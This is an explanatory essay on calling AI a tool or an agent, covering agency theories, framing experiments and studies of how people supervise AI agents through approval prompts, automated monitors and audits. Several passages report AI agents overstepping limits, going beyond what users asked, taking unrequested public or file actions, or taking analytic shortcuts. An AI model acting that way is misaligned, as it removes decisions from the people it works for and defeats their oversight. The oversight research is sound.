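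This result is surprising, but it explains why a simple system can look so purposeful. Much of the purpose came from the people or process that made it. The test is harder to run than the Bayesian one, because the experimenter has to change the environment and give the system a way to find out. The mathematical guarantee that it identifies agents correctly also depends on strong assumptions, including that agents always choose the best action available. Even so, other researchers have adopted the idea. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on it and acknowledges that the AI community's conditions for agency are much looser than those for human agency.

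### One language model in three set-ups

Suppose the same language model, with the same internal numbers, runs in three products:

- **Text completion:** Someone types "The quickest way from Lisbon to Vienna tonight is", and the model continues the sentence.
- **Chat with approval:** A passenger asks for help with the trip. The program proposes each action, such as a search or a payment, and carries it out only if she agrees.
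- **Unattended work:** A passenger types his request in the evening and goes to bed. The program searches, books and pays overnight.

The table gives the likely verdicts, which come from thinking the cases through rather than from experiments.

| | Text completion | Chat with approval | Unattended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shneiderman | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Intentional stance | Adds little | Useful | Very useful |
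| Bayes' rule | Device, if the observer considers only travel goals | Probably an agent, judging by its proposals | Probably an agent, if its steps keep serving the trip |
| Causal test | Not an agent | Possibly an agent | Possibly an agent, with better evidence |

The best way to predict a text completion is to ask what usually follows such an opening. Supposing that the model wants anyone to reach Vienna doesn't improve the prediction. An observer could say that the model wants to write plausible text, and if the Bayesian calculation includes that goal, the model might count as an agent after all. It is less likely to count as one under the causal test, because it gets no information about what happens to the reader and so has nothing to adapt to.

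In the chat, the description "it's trying to get her there by noon" helps predict that the program will propose a route via Frankfurt once the direct flight is full. The program's proposals are better evidence than the completed bookings, because the passenger has filtered the bookings. If she rejects every overnight bus, an observer who sees only the bookings might conclude that the program avoids buses.

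For a causal test, suppose the airline changes its website so that the "confirm" button only holds a seat for a day. A program that reads "seat held, payment due" and then proposes to pay has adapted to a change in what its action does. This is better evidence of agency when the program runs alone overnight than in the chat, where the passenger might have noticed the message and told it what to do. A program that instead reports that the ticket is paid for is behaving more like the thermostat with the cooler.

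Even a successful change of plan may not count as adaptation. The model's internal numbers are frozen, which is why Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy generally isn't an agent. Yet new text can change what a language model does without retraining, much as a person can change her plans after reading a notice. One observer might say that the program has adopted a new policy, and another that it has applied its old policy to a new input. They could agree about everything that happened during the night and still disagree about whether the program adapted.

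*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) treats agency as a matter of degree, which seems sensible here. A program that copes with one changed button has shown a little agency, and one that also copes with a strike and a rejected card has shown more.

Shneiderman's verdict is the same for all three products, so the sleeping passenger can't use it to decide whether to check his bank account in the morning. Shneiderman would presumably answer that the products differ in how much control they leave to the user, a difference he can describe without calling any of them an agent.

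### Does a program that stores plans have desires?

The table classifies the same model differently depending on the program around it, so the program seems to matter as much as the model. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues for agency in "language agents", which keep beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences, because a wide range of philosophical accounts imply that such systems can have beliefs and desires. For example, some philosophers think that having a belief means having a sentence in an inner "language of thought" that plays the right role in behavior. The paper notes that this language is English for language agents. The overnight program might store "arrive in Vienna before noon" and act on it for hours.

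The paper acknowledges that philosophers who think beliefs require inner workings like those of human psychology would disagree. Perrier and Bennett's *Position* (2025) raises a more practical objection. Even with memory and tools added, the underlying model keeps no state of its own between steps, produces partly random output, and is sensitive to small changes in wording. If "arrive before noon" and "get there by 12" led the program to book quite different trips, it would be hard to say that the program had one stable desire. Researchers can measure how often this happens, and the rate may change as models improve.

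*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or agency people attribute to them. It considers the philosopher Grindrod's argument that a model's words can refer to things in the world because the model produces them using a link between its internal states and those things. Even if this is right, the word "Vienna" in the output could refer to the city without the model intending anything by it. This is a fair point about reference, but it doesn't answer List's argument, which rests on how well goals explain behavior.

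### Does agency depend on the observer?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that judging whether a system is an agent first requires four choices: where the system ends and its environment begins, which variables to use when asking what caused an action, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behavior count as adaptation. For the Vienna booking, the system could be the model alone, the model and its surrounding program, or both plus the passenger. Kenton and colleagues similarly accept that what their own method identifies as a decision depends on which variables the researcher includes.

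Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They focus on measures of how well a goal predicts a system's behavior. If a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so these measures can't distinguish looking for cheese from wandering. They accept that researchers could fix technical problems like this one, but it's harder to say exactly what the goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The overnight program might be aiming for the cheapest flight before noon, or for whatever lets it mark the task as finished.

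Looking inside the system may not settle the question either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for the goal to be recognizable from those numbers. Their networks were very simple, though, and Gurnee and Tegmark did find readable information about places and dates in much larger models.

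*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it is not an objective feature of a system. The paper proposes three ordered classes of information processing and argues that genuine agency arises only in the highest. This is only a necessary condition, so it could rule out some systems but couldn't confirm that any particular one is an agent.

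The objection seems to confuse being relative to a frame with being up to the observer. A man walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both are facts. Similarly, once a tester has decided that the system is the model plus its surrounding program, and that the goal is to arrive before noon, an experiment can show whether the system adapts when the button changes, and the tester may well be wrong about the result. "Agent" is a way of describing a system, but how accurate the description is depends on facts about the system. The comparison is imperfect because physics has exact rules for converting between frames, and nobody has such rules for agency.

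### Shah's reply to Shneiderman

Shah mostly agreed with Shneiderman's message. In his reply, which Shneiderman quoted to his mailing list, he called "just a tool" correct "at the ontological level", meaning as a claim about what AI is, but thought it might understate "the practical stakes". Unlike a hammer, he wrote, AI affects what people believe they know and their motivation to learn, and it changes who gets credit for knowledge in ways that obscure accountability. He thought AI could have these effects without having agency, because it is "deployed as if" it did.

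If Shah is right, the practical question is partly independent of the philosophical one. A student who reads a chatbot's fluent explanation may wrongly believe she understands it, whether or not the chatbot has goals.

Shneiderman blames the word "agent" for many of the misconceptions, while Shah blames the way companies deploy the software. Shah liked the word "supertool" and wished he had used it himself, but on his account a company that changed only the word in its advertising would leave much of the problem in place. It would also have to change the product, which is what Shneiderman's control panel for ChatGPT is supposed to do.

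## How do the two descriptions change what people expect?

If the word "agent" causes misconceptions, as Shneiderman thinks, then changing the word should change what people expect. Researchers can test this by changing only a system's framing, meaning the words, images or comparisons used to present it. Few of these experiments use Shneiderman's exact pair of terms, but several use similar ones.

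### A toddler and a shrewd travel executive

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people were asked to plan a vacation from Montreal by typing to a chatbot. Beforehand, participants read a sentence comparing the bot to a "toddler", an "inexperienced teenager", a "shrewd travel executive" or a "trained professional travel assistant". A control group read no comparison. The chatbot was actually a customer-support worker, who answered from a fixed database of flights and hotels and didn't know which description the participant had read.

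Other people had already rated the toddler and the teenager as less competent than the executive and the professional. The 140 participants gave these average ratings, on scales from 1 to 5:

| | Low-competence description | High-competence description |
|---|---|---|
| Usability expected beforehand | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability rated afterwards | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |

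People who expected less of the service ended up liking it more. A second experiment, with 120 participants, used five descriptions of increasing competence. Intention to keep using the service was 4.42 when it was described as a toddler, 3.55 as a "young student" and 3.35 as a trained professional. Most of the benefit came from the toddler description, and the other four didn't differ reliably from one another.

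Describing software as a toddler makes for poor advertising, because people are more interested in trying a service that sounds competent. In a third experiment, 80 people read a description without using the service. Their interest in trying it averaged 2.95 for the competent descriptions and 1.5 for the others. But the competent descriptions also make customers harder to please, so Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting people with a confident description and lowering their expectations once the conversation starts.

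Describing the bot as warm made participants more willing to cooperate with it. They also wrote about 101 words to it instead of 82, and spent about four minutes longer with it. But the description didn't significantly change whether they wanted to keep using it.

The conversations lasted only 15 to 20 minutes, and the hidden worker performed at a human level throughout, so the experiments can't show how people react when a system fails badly. The descriptions all compared the bot to a person, varying only in how capable that person was, and none compared it to a tool.

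### How a description sets a standard

Psychologists have two theories about how expectations affect judgment. According to assimilation theory, people adjust what they perceive towards what they expected, so high expectations should produce high ratings. According to contrast theory, people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations, so high expectations can lead to low ratings.

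The usability ratings fit contrast theory. Between the first and second questionnaires, the average rating rose by 1.61 points for the low-competence descriptions and by 0.48 points for the high-competence ones. Even the "executive" did slightly better than people expected, but it got a lower final rating because they had expected more of it. The results for warmth partly fit assimilation theory, since people who expected a friendly bot cooperated more with it.

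The same reasoning applies to the two passengers who need to reach Vienna. If a company tells the second passenger that he has an agent to handle his travel, he may compare the program with a human travel agent, who would surely mention that the Frankfurt ticket is nonrefundable. The first passenger, who expects a tool for comparing flights, may be satisfied if the filters work. It's less clear what people would expect from a "supertool". Shneiderman intends the word to keep the user in charge, but "super" also suggests great ability, so by this reasoning people could expect as much from a "supertool" as from an "agent".

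### Machine, tool or companion

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared descriptions more directly in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They made three videos, each under five minutes long, based on Dennett's three stances. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, one presented them as tools and explained which tasks they suit, and one presented them as companions with intentions. The introduction, narrator and graphic style were the same in all three.

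The researchers showed 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI the machine, tool or companion video, or no video. Participants then rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos affected some other attitudes, such as trust and general feelings about the models, but not beliefs about their mental capacities.

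This result supports only half of Shneiderman's advice. Presenting a machine as a companion can apparently make people believe it has a mind, so companies' avoiding that presentation should help. But calling the machine a tool didn't make people attribute less of a mind to it than they did without any video. Changing the label may do little to change beliefs that people already hold.

Human-like language doesn't always increase trust either. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, gave 954 people descriptions of fictitious products in either human-like or mechanical language. Overall, participants were no more likely to trust the products with human-like descriptions. Trust seemed to depend more on the combination of the product and the kind of human-like language. Participants only read about the products, so the study can't show whether the wording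 would have affected them during use. It also measured trust, not belief that software has a mind, and someone who believes a system has intentions can trust it less for that reason.

People may not want one description for every task. Research on voice interfaces suggests that users think of the same device as a butler when they give it commands, a librarian when they look something up, and a companion when they chat. Desai, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces*, built an interface that changes its role in this way and compared it with one that always acts as an assistant. The 91 participants liked and enjoyed the changing interface more and were more inclined to adopt it. However, that interface also changed how it spoke, so the study tested a different design as well as a different description.

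### Saying one thing and doing another

Except for the length of the conversations in Khadpe's study, the results so far concern what people say, and it is harder to show that a label changes their behavior.

*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) tested how the label "AI-assisted" affected people pointing at targets on a screen. The label raised their expectations of how well they would perform but didn't change the measured outcomes. The result is clean, but pointing leaves little room for a label to matter, since a target's distance and width predict how long the movement takes for a given person and device (Fitts' law). Believing in AI assistance probably won't make someone's hand faster, but it could easily make her read a contract less carefully.

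*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) suggests that people can know what they are talking to and still be swayed by it. Researchers recruited 2,800 people, and those who had been in a personal dispute discussed it with a chatbot instructed to treat their behavior as reasonable. Some saw no banner above the chat, some saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", and others saw a warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, with or without a statement of the harm this can do. The warnings changed how people perceived the chatbot, but not its influence on how right they felt or whether they intended to repair the relationship. The study didn't observe whether participants acted on those intentions.

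Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment nine months later with 604 people and found an effect closer to behavior. This time, participants also used a language model's answers to look up facts. Those who had seen the machine video, which explained how the model works, were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. The researchers emphasize the result for this video rather than for the one that called the model a tool. A short explanation may therefore do more than a better name to keep users alert.

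### Putting AI on the organization chart

The closest test of "tool" against something like "agent" comes from *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary working paper in which Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. About 31 per cent said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said their organization lists AI agents on its organization or workflow charts.

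The managers then all reviewed the same five documents, which contained deliberate errors. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had drafted the documents, some that an "AI employee" had, and some that a human employee had.

Across the whole sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. It did have effects among managers whose organizations already put AI agents on their charts. Compared with the "AI tool" label, the "AI employee" label had these effects on that group:

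- They caught fewer errors, a fall of 7 percentage points or about 16 per cent.
- They asked for an additional review more often, a rise of 22 percentage points or about 44 per cent.
- They assigned about 9 percentage points less of the accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system.

When the AI was labeled an "AI employee," managers seem to have checked the work less carefully and passed more of the checking to somebody else. They responded differently to the "human employee" label, so they weren't simply treating the AI as they would a person. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, managers were most careful when they thought a human had done the work.

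The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the labels plausibly caused the difference within this group. But the group had fewer than 300 managers, divided among three labels, and an effect that appears in only part of a sample needs to be replicated. Organizations also choose whether to put AI on a chart, and those that do tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI, so something other than the charts may make their managers respond to the label.

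These qualifications are easily lost in summaries. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary by the consulting firm BCG, which employs several of the researchers, reports that managers in a study of more than 1,200 found 18 per cent fewer errors. A reader would reasonably take this as the average effect, but the working paper gives 16 per cent and finds it only in the smaller group.

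In the same survey, managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate or employee were more optimistic about adopting it, but they worried more about their jobs and had less trust in how the organization would use it. Managers whose leaders called it a tool also favored adoption, without the same insecurity. These are only correlations, and a company that intends to replace staff might be more likely to talk about AI employees.

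### Who gets the blame

One manager told Wiles's team that his or her organization had named its AI agent Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there say "Kevin made a mistake" and ask why Kevin did it. Shneiderman worries about this habit of speech.

Research on art suggests that a description can also shift blame and credit between people. According to *Co-creation and ownership for AI radio* (2022), Epstein and colleagues found in 2020 that people differ in how far they see AI as a tool or an agent, and that these views are related to how they divide responsibility and credit among the humans involved. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) reports that describing the AI as an "agent" moved some credit and responsibility from the artist to the technology's developer, even when the artist still made the final selection.

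How much people blame an AI system may depend more on what it does in a scenario than on what it is called. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated the blame that a human, a language model and an "agentic tool" deserved. When the AI had little agency, the human got an average rating of 93, the agentic tool 50 and the language model 48. The difference between the tool and the model was small enough to be chance. When the AI had a medium level of agency, the language model got more blame than the human, with a rating of 70 compared with 28.

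That is a far larger change than any label produced in the managers' study. But the two versions describe different events, so participants may have been responding sensibly to who did what. The experiment shows that people's blame follows their beliefs about a system's agency, but not that calling the same system an agent would have the same effect.

### What people call AI when nobody suggests a word

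Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like". From May 2023 to August 2024, except for a few months, they collected 11,790 usable answers from samples that matched the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. They used software to group similar answers, then combined the groups by hand into 20 types.

Participants pictured AI in many different ways, most often as a tool (10 per cent), a brain (10 per cent), a search engine (9 per cent), an assistant (8 per cent), a robot (8 per cent) or a computer (7 per cent). About 31 per cent of answers described something a person uses, such as a tool, search engine, computer or library, while about 25 per cent described an assistant, robot, child, teacher or friend. This grouping is debatable, since a "robot" could be either a tool or an agent.

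The researchers used a language model to score how human-like each answer was. The score is the logarithm of the ratio P(he or she) / P(it), where P is the probability the model gives to each choice. "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" gets a positive score and counts as human-like. The score can be misleading about individuals, since someone who calls AI a thief is probably complaining about copyright rather than claiming that it has a mind.

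Over the period, human-like descriptions became 34 per cent more common and perceived warmth rose by 41 per cent, while perceived competence fell by 8 per cent. People compared AI more often to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often to a computer or search engine. So the public was already moving away from Shneiderman's preferred language before AI agents became widely available.

People who described AI as warmer and more competent also trusted it more. Demographics and how often people used AI explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the type of metaphor and its warmth, competence and human-likeness raised this to 21 per cent. Cheng and colleagues recommend thinking of AI as a tool rather than a genie or a god, and cite Shneiderman's examples of elevators and cameras in support. But their data can't show that a different metaphor would change anyone's trust, because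 good experiences with a chatbot may lead a person both to trust it and to call it a friend.

Children's ideas have been closer to Shneiderman's. In *Exploring AI Problem Formulation with Children via Teachable Machines*, Dwivedi, Elsayed-Ali and colleagues (2024) asked 10 children aged 8 to 13 to invent an AI system with the help of 9 adults, and used Shneiderman's terms to classify the results. Most of the ideas kept people involved, as supertools do. A few children preferred intelligent agents or social robots, especially those who imagined a machine they wouldn't have to train.

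This is weak evidence about children in general, because the group was small and belonged to a university design team. The children had also trained machines themselves in two earlier sessions, and their task was to invent another machine that a user teaches, which almost requires the user to be involved.

### What happened when people tried AI agents

Companies that sell AI agents promise more than a good search tool, though perhaps less often than the name suggests. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) reviewed 102 products marketed as AI agents and found three kinds of promise: operating other software for the user, creating things such as slides, and providing insight. Of these products, 98 offered to find information and 44 to make recommendations, such as those on Netflix. Only 36 offered automation, so many of the products could just as well have been called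 supertools.

The researchers then watched 31 people use two products that could do all three, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. None had used an AI agent before, although 20 used generative AI daily or almost daily. Each person tried two of three tasks and had 20 minutes for each. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

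Participants were generally impressed. On the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored out of 100, average ratings ranged from 69.2 for making slides with Operator to 90.6 for slides with Manus. Yet people who made slides with Manus complained about crowded text and poor images, and almost none were ready to present them. Some participants praised the agents even after failing to finish a task. Good ratings were therefore weak evidence of good results. METR's programmers similarly believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

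People's expectations were wrong in several ways. Some didn't know how much the agent could do, so they asked for only the first step of a task, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others thought that everything depended on a perfect first request. One person was afraid to ask a question because the answer took so long. The researchers call this "prompt gambling". Unlike a flight website, an empty text box doesn't show users what they can ask for. Shneiderman makes the same complaint about ChatGPT.

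Other participants expected to hand over the work and found that they couldn't. When Google Slides required a sign-in, Operator prompted the user to "take over", and some people thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves. One compared this to giving someone a job and having it thrown back. Operator sometimes froze without an error message, and users blamed the website, their security settings or themselves. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error.

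People wanted different amounts of control, which may be the hardest problem for designers. One participant asked for a pause button "if it's going off the rails" and preferred to plan a trip by hand before comparing it with the agent's version. Others ignored the progress reports and only wanted the finished product. Manus produced a detailed record of its steps, but it moved too fast for many who wanted to follow it. The same screen may disappoint both people who expect a tool and people who expect an assistant.

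The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the word "agent" caused any of these expectations. The researchers also chose tasks they knew the products could do, which probably raised the ratings. OpenAI has since built Operator into ChatGPT. Greater speed and reliability should fix some of the problems, such as the freezing, but won't make it clear to users what to type or make the products better at judging how involved each user wants to be.

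### After months of use

Experience with an AI system might gradually replace the expectations its label created. A passenger whose program has booked twenty good flights has better evidence of its ability than the word "agent" on its website. But the label may also influence which experiences people have. Someone who thinks of the program as a search tool may never let it book a flight, and so never discover that it does this well. If they think of it as an agent, they may stop checking its bookings too early and miss its first expensive mistake.

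Older research gives some support to both possibilities. Khadpe and colleagues cite a study in which expectations still affected people's judgments after weeks of using a service. They also cite interviews with users of voice assistants such as Siri, who kept reaching the assistants' limits and eventually used them only for simple tasks. Experience lowered these users' high expectations, perhaps too far.

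The newer studies provide little evidence about how individuals change over time. Chen's second experiment took place nine months after the first, but with new participants who had just watched the videos. Cheng's survey covers more than a year, but it recruited different people each month. Wiles's results hint that a label's effect may grow stronger once an organization builds the label into everyday work, but the organizations that did this already differed from those that didn't.

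A better test would give the same AI agent to many teams in one company, call it a tool in half the teams and an employee in the other half, and follow them for six months. The researchers would need to count the errors each team catches, since people's ratings can be misleading. They would also need to count the times the agent acted when it should not have. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that when an AI agent sends an email or changes a file, the user has to judge whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether it did the job correctly. A team could become good at finding typos in the agent's emails and still not notice that the agent had sent one to the wrong client.

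## Who stays in control when an agent does the work?

A person who lets an agent handle her email no longer writes the messages, but she has to notice when one goes to the wrong client. Engineers call this supervisory control. The supervisor sets the goals and limits, watches a machine carry out the task, and steps in if something goes wrong. The passenger who asked for a flight to Vienna and went to bed was also a supervisor, although he was asleep for most of the task.

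### The ironies of automation

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about people who supervise automatic systems such as chemical plants and aircraft. Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable. They then leave the operator to do whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, and to check that the machine is doing the rest properly. Bainbridge saw three problems with this arrangement:

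- Monitoring is tiring. Even a motivated person can't keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour.
- Skills fade. An operator who rarely runs the plant by hand becomes slower and clumsier at it. She also knows less about what the plant is doing at that moment, because she hasn't been making the decisions.
- The hardest cases return to the person. The machine copes with ordinary conditions, so the operator has to take over when something unusual happens, which requires more skill than the routine work did.

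The problems get worse as the machine improves, because a machine that rarely fails gives its operator little practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The plant operators usually knew how to run the plant before the machine took over. Many people who use AI agents have never done the task themselves. If someone who can't program has an agent build her a website, she doesn't lose any programming skill, but she also has none to use if the site stops accepting customers' orders.

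### The Boeing 737 MAX

Shneiderman's main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots didn't understand its automation. The plane had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the plane seemed to be pointing up too steeply. MCAS used only one of the plane's two sensors for this angle, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual.

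In October 2018, a faulty reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610. The captain pushed the nose back up more than 20 times, but the plane crashed into the Java Sea. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The pilots could stop MCAS by switching off the motor that adjusts the tail. A different crew had done this on the same Lion Air plane the day before it crashed, and landed safely. The Ethiopian pilots knew about MCAS from warnings issued after the first crash. They switched off the motor too, but by then the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't adjust the tail by hand.

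The first crew lacked knowledge, and the second had too little time to use what they knew, so fading skills don't explain much of this. A switch gives people control only if they know when to use it and can do so before the damage is done.

### Five roles for the user

How much a supervisor can do also depends on what the developers allow. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper describes five levels using one imagined agent, which has the same model, tools and computer at every level. The user asks it to help her understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

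| User's role | What the agent does | What the user still decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches, summarizes reports when asked, completes her code | The whole plan, and whether to accept each suggestion |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks | Who does what, and when to edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for her views | Her preferences and the general direction, through comments and requests for changes |
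| 4. Approver | Does everything unless it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs consent | Which kinds of action need her consent, and yes or no when one comes up |
| 5. Observer | Does everything, and works around obstacles | Whether to switch it off |

When the user is a consultant (level 3), the agent might ask what she wants from the final report. When she is an approver (level 4), the agent has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and only asks her to confirm.

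Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that a more capable agent needn't have more of it. For example, a very capable agent can ask before every step, and one that can only use a calculator can run all day unsupervised. They propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. To find an agent's level, testers would first let it work alone and then add help from a user until it succeeded. The result seems to depend on capability as well as autonomy, which they want to separate, because an agent that never asks for help but does poor work would fail the first round.

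The levels have caught on anyway. The 2025 AI Agent Index grades products by them, and so does the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which is meant for organizations that build their own agents. But the levels describe how an agent is designed to be used, and people may use it differently. For example, an approver who has to click yes to each request but never reads them is effectively an observer.

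### Two errors in 200 actions

A small calculation shows why occasional checking doesn't achieve much. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to finish a job, and each is right with probability 0.99, whatever happened before. The numbers are invented for illustration:

- Probability of no errors at all: 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13
- Expected number of errors: 200 × 0.01 = 2
- Errors that someone who checks one action in ten at random can expect to see: 2 × 0.1 = 0.2

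If a job takes 200 actions, an agent that gets each one right 99 per cent of the time has about a 13 per cent chance of finishing without a mistake. A person who checks 20 of those actions has about an 18 per cent chance of seeing any error, even if she recognizes every one she looks at. For a 90 per cent chance of a faultless job, the agent would have to get each action right about 99.95 per cent of the time.

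In practice, an agent's errors aren't independent of one another. The agent can correct some of them, such as a failed payment, because the website returns an error message and the agent can try again. Others lead to more errors, as when an agent misreads the date of a meeting and then books the flight, the hotel and the taxi for the wrong day.

The supervisor can also do better than checking at random. If only ten of the 200 actions can't be undone, she can check those ten and ignore the rest. Some agents follow this reasoning and ask permission only for consequential actions. The approach works if somebody can tell in advance which ten matter and the supervisor reads the requests.

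### How carefully do people approve?

Much of the available data comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. For a long time, it asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. A later article, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 per cent. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they seem to read at least some of what they are asked to approve.

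Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. For a better test, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, as Bainbridge would have expected.

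Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check, in which a second AI model reviews each action, and the check blocked 89 per cent of them. In August 2026, the company made this check the default for most individual and team subscribers. The comparison comes from the company that sells the product, and it may be unfair to people because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was more cautious in the earlier article, which reported that the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases where Claude had done more than its user wanted. The company also conceded there that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

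If the testers' rate applied to the 200 actions above, someone who looked at every action would catch an average of 0.27 of the two expected errors, hardly more than an attentive person would catch by checking one action in ten.

People outside the software industry did better in a simulation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked those seven 59.6 per cent of the time. Almost nine in ten let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only about one in five let it post publicly that the user was traveling.

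Another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach, although rules made calmly in advance might be expected to protect people better. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when the request appeared, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching requests they saw. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the study can't show this. Yan also assigned some later participants to this group without randomizing. Participants felt highly in control under every design, which is another reason not to judge control by asking people how much they have.

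Professional developers can pay closer attention to an agent's code than to its actions. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code won't reveal every harm, because an agent might delete a folder or read a file of passwords while writing a good program. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review *more* often. The survey can't show why, but heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more requests.

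Agents' requests for approval are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it also approves anything hidden in the script.

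As users gain experience, they seem to approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder reports, from a study of Claude Code use that Anthropic published in February 2026, that new users let the agent run without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, according to Blockchain News, that share was above 40 per cent, and users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, up from about 5 per cent. This could be a better use of attention, since users who don't have to approve harmless requests can watch for real trouble. But people also have more reasons to interrupt an agent that has more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

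### Auditing, monitoring and steering

Approving actions is only one part of supervision. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that a user can intervene effectively only if she knows the agent's limits, can observe what it is doing, and has enough control to change it. They think developers concentrate on intervention because adding a confirmation button is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done. Similarly, the first 737 MAX crew had a switch but lacked the knowledge they needed to use it effectively.

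A study of a computational biology lab that tested AI agents on ordinary research tasks divides oversight into three practices, based on when it happens.

**Auditing** takes place after the agent has finished. In one task, the agent compared how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer was within the accepted range, and the scientists found the mistake only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

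Reviewing an agent's steps can take more time than the task is worth. Researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long.

**Monitoring** takes place while the agent works. Another task was to label each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, looked at a simple graph of the left and right legs, which should alternate. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. A graph like this is more useful to a supervisor than a scrolling log of everything the agent does, but it can't reveal every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video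 frame while the graph still looks fine.

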